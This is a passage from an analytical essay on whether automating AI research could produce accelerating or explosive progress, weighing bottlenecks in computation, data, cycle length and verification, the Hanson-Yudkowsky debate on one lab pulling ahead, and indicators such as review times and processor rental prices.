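This reply works only if experiments of the same kind remain informative. Doubling efficiency also lets the laboratory train a final model equivalent to one trained with twice the computation. If useful experiments have to grow in step with that model, the laboratory can run no more of them than before. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied spending at AI laboratories to find out how easily research labor can replace computation. The limited data suggest that software alone couldn't cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in this way, but nobody has established whether they do.

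Published evidence is mixed on how well small experiments predict results at larger scale. Some optimizers that looked good in small models lost most of their advantage in larger ones, but researchers have also found regular patterns that let them predict a large model's loss from much smaller models. Much of the demand for computation comes from verification, because a large experiment is often the only way to find out whether a small one gave the right answer. Better prediction would reduce the need for large experiments, and AI researchers could work on improving it.

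Data may run short in a similar way. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, models can generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that pass a test. Progress may fall behind in fields such as biology, which need feedback from the physical world that is slower and less reliable.

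### The shortest possible cycle

Some stages take time however many researchers or processors a laboratory has. Ord illustrates why this matters with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI researchers running on those computers then take over all the work of improving them. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months. The whole series would take four years, by which time the computers would be infinitely fast.

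Now suppose no cycle can take less than three months. After three years and nine months, the doublings stop getting shorter, and speed doubles four times a year, a 16-fold annual increase. This growth is still extremely fast, but it is exponential. Ord shows that progress can't become infinite in a finite time unless cycles become arbitrarily short, however much each cycle achieves.

Training sets a minimum time between new models, since the largest runs can take three months or more. Laboratories can partly avoid this limit by improving the same model repeatedly after pretraining. Verification may set a minimum too, because people need time to find out how a model behaves in long-term use. If testing and approval took six months, having ten times as many AI researchers might make each new model much better, but a laboratory would still release only two a year.

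Ord's result describes the shape of growth and doesn't show that rapid progress is unlikely or safe. If research became 10 times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress at the earlier pace, even if research never sped up again.

### Weak links and scarce verification

Jones has long stressed that the weakest part of a process can limit the whole. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a 2026 model by Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which this limit makes AI-driven growth taper off. As AI workers become plentiful, each additional one contributes less, because output increasingly depends on tasks only people can do. The development cycle is limited in the same way. Increasing the production speedup from 10 to 20 times shortens the cycle by less than 7%, and increasing it from 100 to 200 times shortens the cycle by less than 1%.

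The economists' article in World Commerce Review accepts that such bottlenecks matter, but shows that automating new tasks fast enough can overcome them. If people do 40% of the work and AI does the rest instantly, the cycle runs 2.5 times as fast. If AI then takes over half of the remaining human work every year, that limit rises to 5 times after one year, 10 after two and 20 after three. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how soon AI can take over the last tasks, and there is little data on that.

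AI may also speed up only part of the technical work. Suppose two processes each account for half of the computation needed for training, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated that process's computation, training would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect temporary spurts of progress like this, with the largest gains where results are easy to verify. An agent can check in seconds whether a program runs faster, but it may need a large training run to test a new network design.

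Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu argued in 2026 that verification will be the scarce resource. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially, while the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on people's time and experience. As a result, AI can do a growing amount of work that nobody can afford to verify. Companies may use that work anyway, because they keep the savings while others bear part of the harm. Companies also hire fewer beginners when AI does the simple jobs, so fewer people gain the experience that expert reviewers need.

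The argument applies best to work that no proof checker or other dependable automatic test can verify. AI reviewers can reduce the human work there, but they may miss the same errors as the models they review. The forecast therefore depends more on how quickly dependable tests spread to areas that now rely on human judgment than on how much code AI writes.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) includes verification in a model of the feedback loop. The model multiplies the potential gain from better AI by the share that survives evaluation, review and integration into the next system, then divides by how quickly further progress gets harder. If the result is above 1, gains grow from cycle to cycle. Suppose the potential gain is 1.5 times the rise in difficulty. If 60% of it survives, the result is 0.9 and each gain leads to a smaller one. If better verification lets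 80% through, the result is 1.2 and gains grow.

The length of the cycle then determines how fast the gains grow. If each cycle multiplies a gain by 1.5, two cycles a year multiply it by 2.25, and four by about 5. A laboratory could therefore cross the threshold without a sudden jump in its results. Burtsev points out that rapid progress doesn't prove a laboratory has crossed it either, because extra spending alone can speed up progress. Nobody has yet measured the quantities in this model.

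### Whether one project pulls ahead

All these models treat AI progress as one process, but gains might spread to everyone or stay with the laboratory that made them. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this in blog posts in 2008.

Hanson expected AI to need more separate tools and pieces of knowledge than one project could produce alone. Projects that shared or traded components would outdo those that built everything themselves, so improvements would spread and many projects would advance together. He pointed out that earlier leaps in economic growth, such as the Industrial Revolution, had not let one small group outgrow the rest of the world.

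Yudkowsky replied that an AI that could improve its own design would differ from earlier inventions, because each improvement would immediately help produce the next. A project could then turn a small lead into an overwhelming one before others could copy its improvements. He also doubted that components would move easily between AI systems with different designs.

AI development today looks more like Hanson's picture in several ways. Most laboratories use the same basic network design, Muon spread from a public contest to large commercial models, and thousands of models descend from Qwen. But trained abilities do not transfer as easily as code, as the Apertus team found, and companies keep their most valuable findings secret.

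Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones in May 2026. That is a modest lead at today's pace, but if progress became 10 times as fast and copying still took four months, the leader would be ahead by an amount of progress that now takes more than three years. So Yudkowsky could be right about the size of the lead even if Hanson is right that improvements keep spreading.

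Burtsev adds a third possibility, that two laboratories could accelerate together when neither would alone. Suppose each gets back 0.8 of every gain through its own feedback and another 0.3 from the other's improvements. With only its own feedback, each laboratory's gains would shrink, but the two sources add up to 1.1, so the gains grow. Measuring each laboratory separately would then miss that the whole field was accelerating. Sharing improvements helps slower developers keep up, and it can also speed up all the laboratories.

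### How institutions affect the pace

Faster AI research doesn't have to change the rest of the world at the same speed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that people and organizations, more than AI's abilities, will determine how quickly its effects arrive. They take the automation of AI research seriously and expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. But they see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended tasks, which most organizations depend on heavily.

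Evidence from businesses fits their view so far. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Anthropic similarly argues that even if research were fully automated, more intelligent AI would still have to wait decades to learn what a drug does over decades of use.

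This argument is weaker as a forecast of AI research itself. A laboratory can use a new model on the day it is ready, its staff already know how to work with AI, and much of its work has measurable results. Institutions outside the laboratory can still slow its research. For example, local opposition helped stop at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. A forecast therefore needs separate dates for when AI can do something in a laboratory and when most organizations will rely on it.

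### Signs that would change a forecast

No single measurement can show whether an acceleration will last, so it is more useful to follow several quantities over successive generations of models. Ord shows that the strength of feedback over a limited period doesn't determine what happens later, because bottlenecks may appear or disappear.

| What to watch | Would point to faster progress | Would point to slower progress |
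|---|---|---|
| Verification | Review times fall while the rate of later faults stays low | Review queues lengthen, or developers undo more accepted changes |
| Help from better models | Research productivity rises by more than 15% per index point | The gain stays near 9% or falls |
| Experiments | Small trials reliably predict results in large models | Informative trials have to grow with the final model |
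| Length of a cycle | The time between generations keeps falling | It levels off because of training or approval |
| Kind of discovery | AI finds better network designs and training methods | Gains stay confined to code that is easy to time |

Shorter review times indicate progress only if faults don't increase, because a laboratory can shorten its reviews by doing them badly. The number of faults that surface months later is a better guide than the number that reviewers catch.

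The companies hold most of the necessary data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending among staff, computation for experiments and computation for running AI researchers. OpenAI gave one hint in July 2026, when it reported that the share of its research computation used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Without the starting share, outsiders can't tell whether AI coding now takes up a large part of the total.

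The best way to test how far computation limits research would be to give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and processors, then compare their progress. As a much cheaper alternative, Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computation or both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve little, adding AI researchers would probably achieve little too.

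In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) how likely it was that growth in effective computation, which combines software efficiency with the amount of computation, would triple by 2029. The median expert gave it a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. METR later found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. That finding concerns one company and a different measure, but it is a good reason to raise both figures.

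Outsiders can also watch the price of computation. Todd argues in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that if AI workers become as useful as skilled people, companies will bid up the price of the processors that run them. In early 2026, renting an Nvidia H100 processor cost about $2 an hour, and Todd thought the price could approach a typical office wage of about $50 an hour if AI could fully replace a remote worker. Rental prices usually fall by about 30% a year, but they had just risen by 30% in four months. A chip shortage or a surge in ordinary customers could also raise prices, so a rising price is better evidence of AI acceleration when research productivity per index point is rising too.
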